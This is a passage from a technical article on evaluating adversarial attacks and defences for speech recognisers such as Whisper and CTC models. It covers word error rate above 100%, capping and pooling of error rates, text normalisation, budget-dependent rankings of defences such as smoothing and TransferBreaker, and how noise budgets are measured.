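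In an extreme case, Żelasko and colleagues (2021) measured a WER of 485.7% when they attacked an encoder-decoder model on 100 recordings. Their attack took a single large step with a max-norm bound of 0.2. They had trained this version of the model without label smoothing, a technique that discourages overconfident predictions. Substitutions and deletions can account for at most 100 percentage points, so insertions must account for at least 385.7, or nearly four extra words for every word spoken (own calculation).

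A minority of runaway transcripts may be enough to produce such a figure. If 80 of 100 equally long recordings had a WER of 100%, the other 20 would need to average about 2,030% (own calculation). The version trained with label smoothing had a WER of 105.0% under the same attack. A transcript at 105% is probably useless already, so the difference in WER doesn't mean that the attack did almost five times as much harm to the first model.

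Word error rate (WER) exceeds 100% most easily on short recordings. With a three-word reference, each error adds about 33 percentage points, so four wrong words in the output give a WER of 133%. In *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026), 28.7% of the 1,722 segments had three words or fewer. The study found higher WERs on shorter segments but attributes part of that pattern to the metric.

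### Loops, invented sentences and fragments

Under attack, Whisper tends to loop or invent fluent sentences, while CTC models break words into fragments. Nafez and colleagues trace the difference to Whisper's decoder, which keeps generating text from its own previous words even when the attack has corrupted the encoder's description of the speech. A CTC model has no such feedback, and the number of audio frames limits the length of its output.

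Whisper has the same weakness without an attacker. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested three of OpenAI's versions on silence, music and other sounds without speech, and all three wrote some text for every clip. It attributes this to the decoder, which learned to write fluent text and does so when the audio offers little evidence. It also tested clips that repeat a sound a known number of times. In the worst 5% of cases, the "turbo" version wrote at least 18 times too many repeats, while the large-v3 version still had the right number at its 95th percentile.

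Recognisers also loop and invent text on real speech. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators check seven recognisers on 3,611 difficult clips from company earnings calls. On average, only 1.1% of outputs contained loops. The model with the most loops, at 3.1%, had a WER of 110.5%, while the other six ranged from 31.5% to 74.2%. A few very long outputs probably account for much of the gap. Some transcripts with low WERs also contained invented text, including one with a WER of 6.25%.

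The two attacked transcripts that Nafez and colleagues print can be scored by hand (own calculation). The Portuguese sentence about the late train has ten words. Whisper's output, the subtitle credit and the thanks for watching, has seven words, none of which match. Correcting it takes seven substitutions and three deletions, so the WER is 100%. An empty transcript would also score 100%, with ten deletions.

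The Polish phrase "zbiory były obfite" ("the harvests were plentiful") has three words, and the CTC model transcribed it as five fragments. This counts as three substitutions and two insertions, for a WER of 167%. The CER is only 33%, because most of the letters are still there. The fragments have a much worse WER than the false Portuguese sentence, even though a Polish speaker could probably guess two of the three words, while a reader of the Portuguese would learn nothing about the train.

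Nafez and colleagues call Whisper's errors "insertion-dominated" and those of CTC models "substitution/deletion-dominated", but their own evidence fits these labels poorly. The Portuguese example contains no insertions, and the highest WER in their main results, 171.0%, belongs to a CTC model. That model must have inserted at least 71 words for every 100 spoken (own calculation). The models differ more clearly in how their transcripts read than in the types of error they make.

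### Capping the rate

Capping each recording's WER at 100% is one way to stop a few loops from dominating an average. Suppose one defended recogniser has a WER of 20% on one recording and 300% on another, while a second has 90% on both. The cap lowers the first defence's mean from 160% to 60% and leaves the second's at 90%, so the first now looks better instead of the second (own calculation). Capping only the final mean would give the first defence 100%, and the second would still look better.

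Match error rate has a similar effect. It divides the edits by the edits plus the correct words:

$$\mathrm{MER}=\frac{S+D+I}{S+D+I+C}$$

This measure can never exceed 100%. On ordinary speech it barely differs from WER. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) found averages of 9.9% and 10.2%. Under attack the two can diverge. The Polish fragments would score 100% instead of 167%, the same as the false Portuguese sentence. Von Neumann and colleagues object that a bounded measure can register only so many errors.

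Capping word error rate at 100% makes sense when measuring how much of the speech an attack destroyed, since that share cannot exceed 100%. The uncapped rate is better for someone who has to read, store or pay for the extra text. A comparison of defences needs to cap all the rates or none of them, and it helps to report separately the share of recordings above 100%.

### Pooling and averaging

There are two ways to combine many recordings into one rate. If recording $i$ has $e_i$ errors and $N_i$ reference words, and there are $n$ recordings, then

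$$\text{pooled}=\frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i N_i}\qquad\qquad\text{averaged}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{e_i}{N_i}$$

*Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) explains that pooling weights every reference word equally, while averaging weights every recording equally. If a five-word recording has every word wrong and a 20-word recording has two errors, the pooled rate is 7 errors in 25 words, or 28%. The averaged rate is halfway between 100% and 10%, or 55% (own calculation).

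Attack papers use both. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) averages over recordings, while Xie and colleagues lead with the pooled rate to match earlier work on live attacks. They also report other measures, which makes their June 2026 paper a good illustration of how far the numbers for one experiment can differ. In their strongest setting, the attacker hears one second of speech and then disturbs the next three. The results for 1,850 LibriSpeech recordings were:

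| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacked WER, pooled | 35.6% |
| Attacked WER, averaged over recordings | 49.6% |
| Median rise in WER | 33 points |
| Recordings whose WER rose by at least 10 points | 76.5% |
| Recordings whose WER rose by at least 100 points | 14.6% |

The gap between the pooled and averaged rates under attack comes from the shorter recordings. Three seconds of noise cover most of a short sentence but only a small part of a long one. The median attacked WER was 93.3% for sentences of 6 to 15 words and 27.2% for longer ones. Before the attack, the two rates were almost identical, at 2.05% pooled and 2.16% averaged, so a reader could not have predicted the gap from the clean results.

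Xie and colleagues tried four versions of their attack in twelve settings. Pooling and averaging give different error rates but rank the versions the same way in every setting (own count). Comparing a pooled rate from one paper with an averaged rate from another can mislead. One of the weaker versions reached 38.7% averaged, which looks stronger than the best version's 35.6% pooled, but the weaker version's pooled rate was only 28.3%.

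Another measure is the share of recordings whose word error rate rises by at least a set amount. A recording that sends the recogniser into a loop then counts only once, however long the loop runs. But short sentences reach a fixed threshold more easily. To raise the word error rate by at least ten percentage points takes one extra error in a six-word sentence and three in a 30-word sentence.

Xie and colleagues also scored the three attacked seconds alone, but only for perturbations computed on one model and used against another. In the strongest transfer between two CTC models, the pooled WER for whole recordings was 19.1%, and WER rose by at least ten points in 51.0% of recordings. Within the attacked window, the median WER was 55.6%. Most of that difference probably comes from the untouched speech on either side, though some may come from comparing a median with a pooled rate. The window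 score better measures how destructive the noise is where it occurs, while the whole-recording score shows how much of the transcript a user would lose.

Pooling also works for recordings that contain no speech. Their reference transcripts have zero words, so they have no WER of their own and cannot be included in an average. In a pooled rate, any words the recogniser outputs for them count as insertions.

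### Tidying the text before scoring

Whisper writes capitals, punctuation and digits, while many CTC models write plain words. Scoring programs usually normalise both texts first, converting them to a common form. This can halve the WER. For one collection of transcripts from 2024, *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* reports a WER of 21.83% on the raw text, 11.29% after lowercasing and removing punctuation, and 10.16% after fuller normalisation.

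Normalisation can also create errors. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) tested the widely used normaliser that OpenAI released with Whisper. The normaliser turned the spoken words "twelve twenty-five" into "1225" but the transcript "12:25" into "12 25", which made two errors in a three-word sentence. In a contrived list of numbers, it merged the reference into the single word "3002" but left the five numbers in the transcript separate. This gave a correct transcript a WER of 500%, higher than the 485.7% that Żelasko and colleagues measured under attack.

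Such cases are rare, but the average effect is large enough to matter. On Polish parliamentary speech, Whisper's WER was 15.3% against a transcript with the numbers written out and 13.3% after the researchers normalised the numbers in both the transcript and Whisper's output. Normalisation can also change which of two systems scores better. On another Polish collection, prompting Whisper to write numbers as words lowered its WER from 7.9% to 7.5% without number normalisation, but raised it from 7.0% to 7.2% with it.

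OpenAI's program converts numbers only in English. *What is lost in Normalization?* found that standard normalisation damages text in several Indian languages and makes recognisers look better than they are. OpenAI's program also deletes anything in brackets, so if an attack made Whisper invent a caption such as "[applause]", the caption would disappear before scoring.

A difference of two percentage points hardly matters when an attack raises the WER from 16.4% to 92.6%, but it matters a good deal when comparing the clean WERs of defences, which are often close. Nafez and colleagues, for example, report average clean WERs only 1.4 points apart for ordinary adversarial training and their own defence.

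### Percentage points and relative increases

A rise from 10% to 15% is an increase of five percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. Żelasko and colleagues use both kinds of figure in one sentence, describing one attack as adding 50% in relative terms and giving the WER under a stronger one as 78% absolute. The first attack raised the WER from 10.9% to 14.5%, which is 3.6 points, or 33% in relative terms.

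A relative increase in WER can sound alarming when the clean WER is low. Khare and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their attack increased WER by up to 980%. Their figures rose from 0.5 to 5.4. These appear to be wrong words per clip, because the researchers give the distance between a clip's text and an unrelated phrase as five or six. If the clips had about five words each, the WER rose from roughly 10% to 108%, or by 98 points (own calculation).

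*SoundBreak* (2026) reports the attacked WER and its difference from the clean WER in points, so a reader can calculate the clean WER and the relative rise. Xie and colleagues also switch to differences when they compare two datasets, because their CTC model had a clean WER of 2% on LibriSpeech and 26% on Common Voice. The same trained attack raised WER by a median of 33 points on LibriSpeech and 183 on Common Voice. The rise was about 16 times the clean WER on LibriSpeech but only 7 times on Common Voice (own calculation), so the relative figures reverse the order.

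Even when the damage is measured in points, the two collections are not fully comparable, because their clips differ in length. Common Voice clips last 5.3 seconds on average, so three seconds of noise cover more than half of a typical clip. The LibriSpeech recordings that Xie and colleagues used for training average 12.7 seconds. The shorter clips therefore probably explain some of the greater damage on Common Voice.

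## Comparing defences at the same level of noise

When researchers attack two defended recognisers within the same noise budget, they usually conclude that the defence with the lower attacked WER protects better. Write $\hat W_A(b)$ for the attacked WER measured with defence A at budget $b$. The argument goes from

$$\hat W_A(b)<\hat W_B(b)$$

to the conclusion that A is the better defence, and it needs four premises:

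1. The budgets are equal, so the attacker is as free to disturb the speech in one test as in the other.
2. The attack is near the worst possible, so no other perturbation in the budget would do much more damage.
3. WER tracks the harm, so the transcript with more word errors is also the more damaging one.
4. The sample is representative of the speech that the recogniser will have to transcribe.

The premises don't have to hold exactly. An attack that finds only half of the possible damage makes both defences look better than they are, but their order stays the same if the shortfall is similar for both. The ranking can be wrong when the shortfalls differ. Suppose an attack raises the WER to 30% with defence A and 40% with defence B, while the worst perturbations within the budget would raise it to 80% and 45%. A looks better in the test although B is much safer, and the researchers couldn't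 tell this from the two measured figures.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that an image classifier can score well because its defence is strong or because the attack is weak, and that evaluators who always run the same fixed set of attacks cannot tell which. Speech recognisers have a similar problem. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, transformer models resisted PGD better than models built from LSTMs, an older kind of network. The order was reversed under a targeted attack, though the two attacks also had different aims.

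### Clean speech and random noise

A WER measured under attack is hard to interpret without two baselines, the WER on clean audio and the WER under random noise. The second baseline shows how much of the damage comes from noise alone and how much from the attacker's calculations.

Olivier and Raj's 2022 study of Whisper has both baselines. The random noise was white noise, which has equal energy at all frequencies, and it had 10,000 times the energy of the computed noise. The WERs for Whisper's five multilingual sizes, and for a model from the SpeechBrain toolkit, were:

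| Recogniser | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Whisper base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| SpeechBrain transformer | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |

For every size of Whisper, the faint adversarial noise did slightly more damage than the much louder white noise. The SpeechBrain model, trained only on LibriSpeech, was an exception. It did far worse than the similarly sized small Whisper model under white noise, but the two were almost level under attack. Olivier and Raj concluded that Whisper's large and varied training set had not made it more robust to untargeted attacks.

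A strict control would use random noise at the same 40 dB as the attack, whereas white noise at 0 dB has far more energy. Random noise at 40 dB would probably hardly affect a model that still transcribes two words in three at 0 dB. In a closer comparison, Nafez and colleagues mixed babble (many people talking at once) into Polish speech at 15 dB. This noise has about 16 times the energy that their 27 dB attack budget allows (own calculation). It raised the WER of a fine-tuned Whisper-medium model from 9.6% to 12.9%, while the attack raised it to 86.7%. Nearly all the attack's damage therefore came from the shape of the perturbation rather than its loudness.

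The clean baseline matters most for defences that disturb the recogniser's input. Olivier and Raj's smoothing test on the base Whisper model used two strengths of added noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each sample:

| | Clean | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

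The stronger smoothing was worse than the weaker in all three columns.

Subtracting the clean WER from the attacked WER is useful for judging an attack on a single system, but when comparing defences it is better to report the two separately. Subtraction would put the two smoothing strengths in the wrong order. At 35 dB, the attack added 26.0 points with the weaker smoothing and only 18.7 with the stronger (own calculation), because the stronger smoothing already caused more errors without an attack. In the extreme case, a recogniser that always returned an empty transcript would have a WER of 100% with or without an attack, so the attack would add nothing.

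### Smoothing, enhancement and voting

In 2021, Olivier and Raj tested a more elaborate form of smoothing, mainly on DeepSpeech2, a CTC model. They tried two strengths of noise. For most recordings, the weaker noise (σ = 0.01) was 10 to 14 dB below the speech and the stronger (σ = 0.02) was 7 to 11 dB below it. Both are much louder than an attack 25 or 30 dB below the speech, and loud enough to obscure the speech, so the researchers added three repairs.

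For noisy training, they trained the model for one more pass on speech with the same random noise. For speech enhancement, they filtered the noisy recording before recognition, using a classical method that estimates how much stronger the speech is than the noise. For the word-by-word vote over 16 runs, they used ROVER, a program that the US standards institute NIST introduced in 1997 to merge the outputs of different recognisers. ROVER starts from one transcript and aligns the others to it one at a time, using the timing of each word and as few edits as possible. It then keeps the most frequent word at each position.

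They combined these into two defences. The "trained" defence consists of smoothing, noisy training and voting. The "off-the-shelf" defence replaces noisy training with enhancement, so it doesn't require retraining the recogniser. For comparison, they tested MP3 compression, which discards some of the detail in a recording.

The attack was white-box PGD with 50 steps, adapted to each smoothing defence. The researchers ran it at six budgets on the first 100 recordings of LibriSpeech's clean test set and capped the WER at 100%:

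| Defence | Clean | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 63 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MP3 compression | 9 | 59 | 71 | 79 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained, σ = 0.01 | 9 | 31 | 43 | 59 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Off-the-shelf, σ = 0.01 | 20 | 34 | 46 | 60 | 70 | 92 | 100 |
| Trained, σ = 0.02 | 14 | 34 | 46 | 60 | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| Off-the-shelf, σ = 0.02 | 36 | 40 | 46 | 56 | 71 | 83 | 100 |

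Without a defence, the recogniser's word error rate is 63% at the quietest noise level and reaches 100% by 25 dB (lower dB values mean louder noise). With MP3 compression, the rate is somewhat lower and reaches 100% at 20 dB. The four smoothing defences start much lower, between 31% and 40%, and stay close together as far as 25 dB, then spread out. At 15 dB, both trained defences are at 100%, while the off-the-shelf ones are at 92% and 83%. At 10 dB, they all reach 100%.

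The researchers also tested the parts separately and in combination. At 25 dB and σ = 0.01, smoothing alone gave a WER of 84% and noisy training alone 82%, but the two together gave 57%. Adding the vote left this almost unchanged, at 59%. Voting was more useful on clean speech, where it lowered the WER of plain smoothing from 34% to 29%. So most of the protection came from combining the random noise with a recogniser, or a filter, that could handle it.

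Without repairs, the stronger smoothing could be worse than no defence. At 35 dB its WER was 79%, against 63% for the undefended recogniser, because the random noise alone had raised the WER to 72%. At 30 dB the smoothed recogniser did better, with a WER of 82% against 89%.

### A ranking that depends on the budget

The same reversal occurs between two of the complete defences. The trained defence with σ = 0.01 has a lower attacked WER than the off-the-shelf defence with σ = 0.02 at 35 dB (31% against 40%) and at 30 dB (43% against 46%). From 25 dB on, its attacked WER is higher (59% against 56%, then 81% against 71%, then 100% against 83%). Straight lines between the measured points cross at about 27.5 dB, where both defences have an attacked WER of 51% (own calculation). A test only at 27 dB, the budget that Nafez and colleagues later chose, would have shown almost no difference.

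The crossing probably occurs because stronger smoothing noise can drown out a louder perturbation but makes speech harder to recognise at every perturbation budget. This harm is most visible when the attack is quiet, and the benefit becomes clearer as the attack gets louder.

The exact position of the crossing is uncertain because the gaps at 30 and 25 dB are only three points, measured on 100 recordings. Olivier and Raj also give two different clean WERs for the off-the-shelf defence with σ = 0.02 on those recordings, 31% in one table and 36% in another, perhaps because the random noise differed between runs. The gaps of 10 points at 20 dB and 17 points at 15 dB are less likely to be due to chance.

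Such reversals are common among image classifiers. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When each pixel value could change by up to 1/255 of the brightness scale, adversarial training had the lowest error rate, at 38%. At 8/255 it had the highest, at 92%, while the best method had 73%. They also proved that, for any two separate sets of noise budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error throughout the first set and the other throughout the second. Of 22 papers on robustness they examined from major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported only a single budget.

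In newer work, the ranking of defences still depends on the noise budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget on CIFAR-10 under one common measure of noise, 17 defences moved by at least five places. To avoid having to pick a single budget, they propose scoring each defence over its whole curve. They compare its result at each budget with the best that any defence in the pool achieved, and the score depends on the total shortfall.

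A whole-curve score still requires someone to choose the range of budgets and how much weight each part of it gets. The two crossing speech defences show how much this can matter. The table gives their attacked WERs averaged over three ranges (own calculation):

| Budgets included | Trained, σ = 0.01 | Off-the-shelf, σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 to 25 dB | 44.3% | 47.3% |
| 35 to 20 dB | 53.5% | 53.3% |
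| 35 to 10 dB | 69.0% | 66.0% |

The trained defence does better over the narrowest range, the off-the-shelf defence does better over the widest, and they perform almost equally in between. Spacing the budgets evenly by amplitude instead of in decibels would favour the off-the-shelf defence further, because half of all amplitudes up to the 10 dB limit lie between 16 and 10 dB. Noise at those levels would be of little use to an attacker who needs it to go unnoticed, but someone uploading a recording to get past a moderation filter might accept noise that listeners can plainly hear. The range should therefore depend on which attackers the defender expects, and readers can choose their own range if the curve is published.

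### Two ways to state the gain

A reader of such curves can either fix the noise and see how far the defence lowers the WER, or fix the WER and see how much noise the attacker needs to reach it.

Olivier and Raj's two summaries of the first kind differ slightly. In the introduction to their 2021 paper, they write that the WER under denial-of-service attacks improves by "30 to 50%" for their best model. In the results section, they give an improvement of 20 to 50 percentage points for budgets of 20 dB or quieter. The second range is more accurate, because in their table the four smoothing defences on DeepSpeech2 lower the WER by 19 to 46 points at those budgets (own calculation).

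The trained defence with σ = 0.01 lowers the WER by 32 points at 35 dB, 46 at 30 dB and 41 at 25 dB, but only 19 at 20 dB. These results don't match the introduction's figure even as relative reductions, because the undefended WER at 20 dB is 100%, so 19 points is also 19%. The off-the-shelf defence with σ = 0.01 comes closer to the introduction's figure, with relative reductions of 30% to 48%, although its clean WER is more than twice as high. A single figure for the improvement also can't show how quickly it disappears, since the trained defence's gain falls from 46 points at 30 dB to zero by 15 dB.

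For the second reading, Olivier and Raj looked at the noise needed to push the WER to 100%. An attack at 25 dB was enough against the undefended recogniser, and one at 20 dB was enough against MP3 compression. Their own defences failed completely only at 10 to 15 dB. Against these defences, the attacker therefore needed 10 to 15 dB more noise than against the undefended recogniser, which is about 10 to 32 times the energy, or three to six times the amplitude (own calculation). The true thresholds could differ by a few decibels because the researchers tested in steps of 5 dB.

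Stating the gain this way is useful when a defender knows how much noise an attacker can add without being noticed. It also suits targeted attacks that search for the quietest successful perturbation. Such an attack succeeded at 27 dB on average against the undefended recogniser. Against the trained defence it needed louder noise, at 14 dB for σ = 0.01 and 8 dB for σ = 0.02, and against the stronger off-the-shelf defence it needed 5 dB.

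The crossing remains, however, when the WER is fixed. The table shows how loud the noise must be to reach three levels of attacked WER, interpolated linearly between the measured points (own calculation). A lower figure means the attack needs louder noise, and so the defence is better.

| Attacked WER | Trained, σ = 0.01 | Off-the-shelf, σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31 dB | 35 dB |
| 50% | 28 dB | 28 dB |
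| 80% | 20 dB | 16 dB |

The trained defence is better if a transcript with 40% of its words wrong is already useless, while the off-the-shelf defence is better if the defender only needs a few words in five to be correct. This comparison requires choosing an error level instead of a noise level, which may be easier when the use of the transcript is known.

### TransferBreaker

Nafez and colleagues published a much larger comparison in October 2026. It covers three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic) and four models (Whisper-medium, Whisper-large-v3-turbo and the CTC models XLSR and MMS), all at a budget of 27 dB.

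TransferBreaker, the defence proposed by Nafez and colleagues, is a form of adversarial training for private recognisers fine-tuned from public ones. Standard adversarial training uses perturbations computed on the private model itself. The researchers consider this too broad because it uses the model's capacity on attacks that an outsider with only the public model couldn't compute.

They therefore changed the perturbations used in training. For about half of the training steps, they compute the perturbation on the public model alone. For the rest, they blend the gradients of the two models, relying mostly on the public model at first and moving to an equal mix by the last step. They also penalise the private model if an attacked recording changes its encoder's description of the speech too much. In full, training minimises

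$$L_t(x,y)+4\,L_t(x+\delta,y)+\frac{2.5}{d}\,\big\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $L_t$ is the private model's loss and $h_t$ its encoder's output, $h_b$ is the output of the public model's encoder, and $d$ is the number of values in that output. The first term rewards accuracy on clean speech and the second accuracy on attacked speech. The third pulls the description of the attacked recording towards the public model's description of the clean one. For Whisper-medium on Polish, one pass of this training took 5.20 hours, about 1.8 times as long as standard adversarial training.

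The attacker in the main test computed the noise on the public model. Averaged over the twelve combinations of language and model, the results were:

| Training | Clean WER | Attacked WER |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

TransferBreaker had a lower attacked WER than standard adversarial training in all twelve cases, by 8.9 to 26.0 points, and a lower clean WER in eleven (own count). The exception was the turbo version of Whisper on Polish, where clean WER was 11.8% with TransferBreaker and 10.8% with standard adversarial training. The reduction in attacked WER averaged about 19 points on the Whisper models and 11 on the CTC models (own calculation), so the size of the benefit depends on the recogniser's design.

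For Whisper-medium in two languages, Nafez and colleagues also tested two defences that alter only the recording. CleanUNet is a denoiser for ordinary background noise, and the purifier is built on a diffusion model, a type of generative model. Each cell gives the clean WER and then the attacked WER:

| Defence | Polish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 9.6% / 86.7% | 12.5% / 83.6% |
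| CleanUNet | 10.9% / 64.2% | 14.2% / 62.5% |
| Purifier | 23.1% / 51.8% | 29.4% / 54.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 12.9% / 44.0% | 16.1% / 42.9% |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0% / 24.2% | 15.1% / 21.7% |

TransferBreaker did better than both the purifier and standard adversarial training on clean and attacked speech. CleanUNet had a slightly lower clean WER than TransferBreaker, but under attack the recogniser still got well over half of the words wrong. The purifier ran with its developers' recommended settings. Tuning them to these languages might help, but the purifier would have to improve a great deal to match TransferBreaker.

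This evidence covers more speech and a wider range of models than the 2021 results, but it shows TransferBreaker's lead over the other defences only at 27 dB. Nafez and colleagues also varied the budget from 17 to 37 dB on Polish, but in those tests they compared TransferBreaker only with plain fine-tuning. The gap at 27 dB is 20 points on Polish Whisper-medium, so another defence seems unlikely to overtake TransferBreaker close to that level, but one could at much louder noise.

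A comparison within the same paper shows how much the result depends on the choice of attack. Nafez and colleagues tried a simpler version of their method that trained only on perturbations from the public model and kept the penalty on the encoder. They tested it on Polish and Portuguese with three of the models. In all six cases, its clean and attacked WERs were both lower than the full method's (own count). On Portuguese Whisper-medium, for example, the simpler version had a WER of 14.2% clean and 17.9% attacked, against 15.1% and 21.7% for the full method. If defences were judged only by attacked WER, the researchers should have dropped the blended perturbations. They kept them to protect against attackers who know how the defence works, but this test did not measure that protection.

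### How common attacks have to be

Plain fine-tuning has the lowest clean WER in the last table and TransferBreaker the lowest attacked WER. The better choice therefore depends on how often attacks occur. If a share $p$ of the incoming speech is under attack, and $C_A$ is the clean WER with defence A, the overall WER is

$$(1-p)\,C_A+p\,\hat W_A$$

Suppose A has the higher clean WER and the lower attacked WER, and B the reverse. The two have the same overall WER when

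$$p^*=\frac{C_A-C_B}{(C_A-C_B)+(\hat W_B-\hat W_A)}$$

and A is better whenever attacks are more common than that. For Portuguese Whisper-medium, TransferBreaker adds 2.6 points to the clean WER of plain fine-tuning and takes 61.9 off the attacked WER. The break-even share is 2.6/64.5, or about 4%. The same calculation for the other defences, always against plain fine-tuning, gives (own calculation):

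| Defence | Portuguese | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| TransferBreaker | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| CleanUNet | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Standard adversarial training | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| Purifier | 36.7% | 27.9% |

On Portuguese speech, the purifier gives a lower overall WER than no defence only if attackers disturb more than a third of the recordings. For TransferBreaker, one recording in 25 is enough. If attackers disturbed 1% of the speech, overall WER would be 13.2% with plain fine-tuning, which has no defence, and 15.2% with TransferBreaker. At 10%, it would be 19.6% with plain fine-tuning, 15.8% with TransferBreaker and 31.9% with the purifier.

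CleanUNet is never the best choice in this calculation, even though no other defence beats it on both clean and attacked WER. Its clean WER is slightly lower than TransferBreaker's, so it does better than TransferBreaker when attacks are rare enough, but plain fine-tuning does better than both at those attack rates.

Across all twelve combinations of language and model, TransferBreaker's break-even share ranges from 0.2% to 7.0%. These figures are sensitive to small errors in the clean WER. For Portuguese, the break-even share would be 1.6% if TransferBreaker actually raised the clean WER by one point, and 6.1% if it raised it by four. Nafez and colleagues give no error bars, because repeating the training would have cost too much.

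In the crossing curves of 2021, the off-the-shelf defence with σ = 0.02 had an attacked WER 17 points below that of the trained defence with σ = 0.01 at 15 dB. But its clean WER was 36%, compared with 9% for the trained defence, so by the same calculation it would be the better choice only if at least 61% of recordings were attacked. At 20 dB, the share rises to 73% (own calculation). For almost any ordinary service, the trained defence would be preferable at every budget, although its WER is higher in half of the comparisons under attack.

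All these shares rest on the assumption that every word error does equal harm, which is often false. If a platform transcribes uploads to find banned content, errors in a harmless cooking video may do almost no harm, while errors in an attacked recording let the content through. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as any other, the break-even share for Portuguese falls to 0.4% for TransferBreaker and 5.5% for the purifier (own calculation). By contrast, attacks on a person dictating letters at home are probably very rare, so even TransferBreaker's 2.6 extra errors per 100 words would do more harm than the defence prevents.

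Dividing speech into clean and attacked also leaves out recordings of poor quality. Nafez and colleagues compressed their Polish test speech at a low bit rate with a codec used for mobile calls. The WER of the fine-tuned Whisper-medium model rose from 9.6% to 17.8%, while TransferBreaker's rose from 12.0% to 15.6%. TransferBreaker also had the lower WER on compressed speech with both CTC models in the test. In babble, its WER was lower on the CTC models but slightly higher on Whisper, at 13.2% against 12.9%. At Whisper's error rates on clean and compressed speech, a telephone service with more than about 52% of its calls compressed in this way would have fewer errors with TransferBreaker even if nobody attacked it (own calculation).

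## Whether equal noise budgets are equal

Ranking two defences by their WER under attack assumes that equal noise budgets give the attacker equal freedom to disturb the speech. Two tests at 27 dB may not meet this condition, because researchers calculate decibel figures in different ways, and noise of the same energy can differ in how much it damages a transcript and how easily people hear it.

### Max-norm bounds and decibels

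Under a fixed max-norm bound $\epsilon$, the SNR depends on how loud the speech is. If the speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of $r$ and the noise moves every sample by the full $\epsilon$, then

$$\mathrm{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{r}{\epsilon}$$

This is the loudest noise that the bound allows. The table gives it for three speech levels and four bounds that researchers have used (own calculation):

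| Max-norm bound | Loud speech, r = 0.1 | Medium, r = 0.05 | Quiet, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 36 dB | 30 dB | 16 dB |
| 0.005 | 26 dB | 20 dB | 6 dB |
| 0.02 | 14 dB | 8 dB | −6 dB |
| 0.1 | 0 dB | −6 dB | −20 dB |

The same bound allows noise with 100 times as much energy relative to the speech for the quiet speaker as for the loud one. The average attacked WER under a fixed bound therefore depends partly on how loudly people spoke and how they set their microphones. That probably matters more for Common Voice, with its varied microphones, than for LibriSpeech.

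An evaluation can also limit the energy directly and set no bound on individual samples. This gives the attacker more freedom, even if the loudest permitted noise has the same SNR. A recording of $n$ samples in which every sample moves by $\epsilon$ has a noise norm of $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who only has to keep the norm below $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ can do the same, but can also leave some samples alone and change others by more than $\epsilon$. For small perturbations, with $g_i$ again standing for the rate at which the loss responds to sample $i$, the largest possible gains in loss are

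$$\text{max-norm: } \epsilon\sum_i|g_i| \qquad\qquad \text{energy: } \epsilon\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2}$$

If an energy limit and a per-sample amplitude limit allow the same total noise energy, the energy limit allows at least as large an increase in the loss, to first order. The two increases are equal only if the loss is equally sensitive to every sample. If the loss is equally sensitive to a quarter of the samples and insensitive to the rest, the energy limit allows twice the increase (own calculation).

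*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* tested PGD on several undefended recognisers under both kinds of limit. The recognisers ranked in the same order under both, except that a transformer encoder with CTC did better, relative to the others, under the max-norm bound than under the energy limit. The choice of limit therefore had little effect on that ranking, but it could change the rank of a defence that resembles the transformer.

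### A bound is only a ceiling

An attack doesn't have to use its whole budget. If PGD moves half of the samples by the full $\epsilon$ and leaves the rest unchanged, the noise is 3 dB quieter than the bound allows. If the changes are spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, it is 4.8 dB quieter (own calculation).

The difference can be much larger. In Olivier and Raj's 2022 study of Whisper, perturbations with bounds of 0.005 and 0.0015 had average SNRs of 38 and 49 dB. For noise that filled either bound to have that SNR, the speech would need a root-mean-square amplitude of about 0.4, which is far louder than most read speech. At a more ordinary speech level of 0.05, an SNR of 38 dB means the noise had about an eighth of the amplitude that the 0.005 bound allowed (own calculation). A reader who converted that bound with the table above would expect an SNR of 20 dB and overestimate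 the noise by 18 dB.

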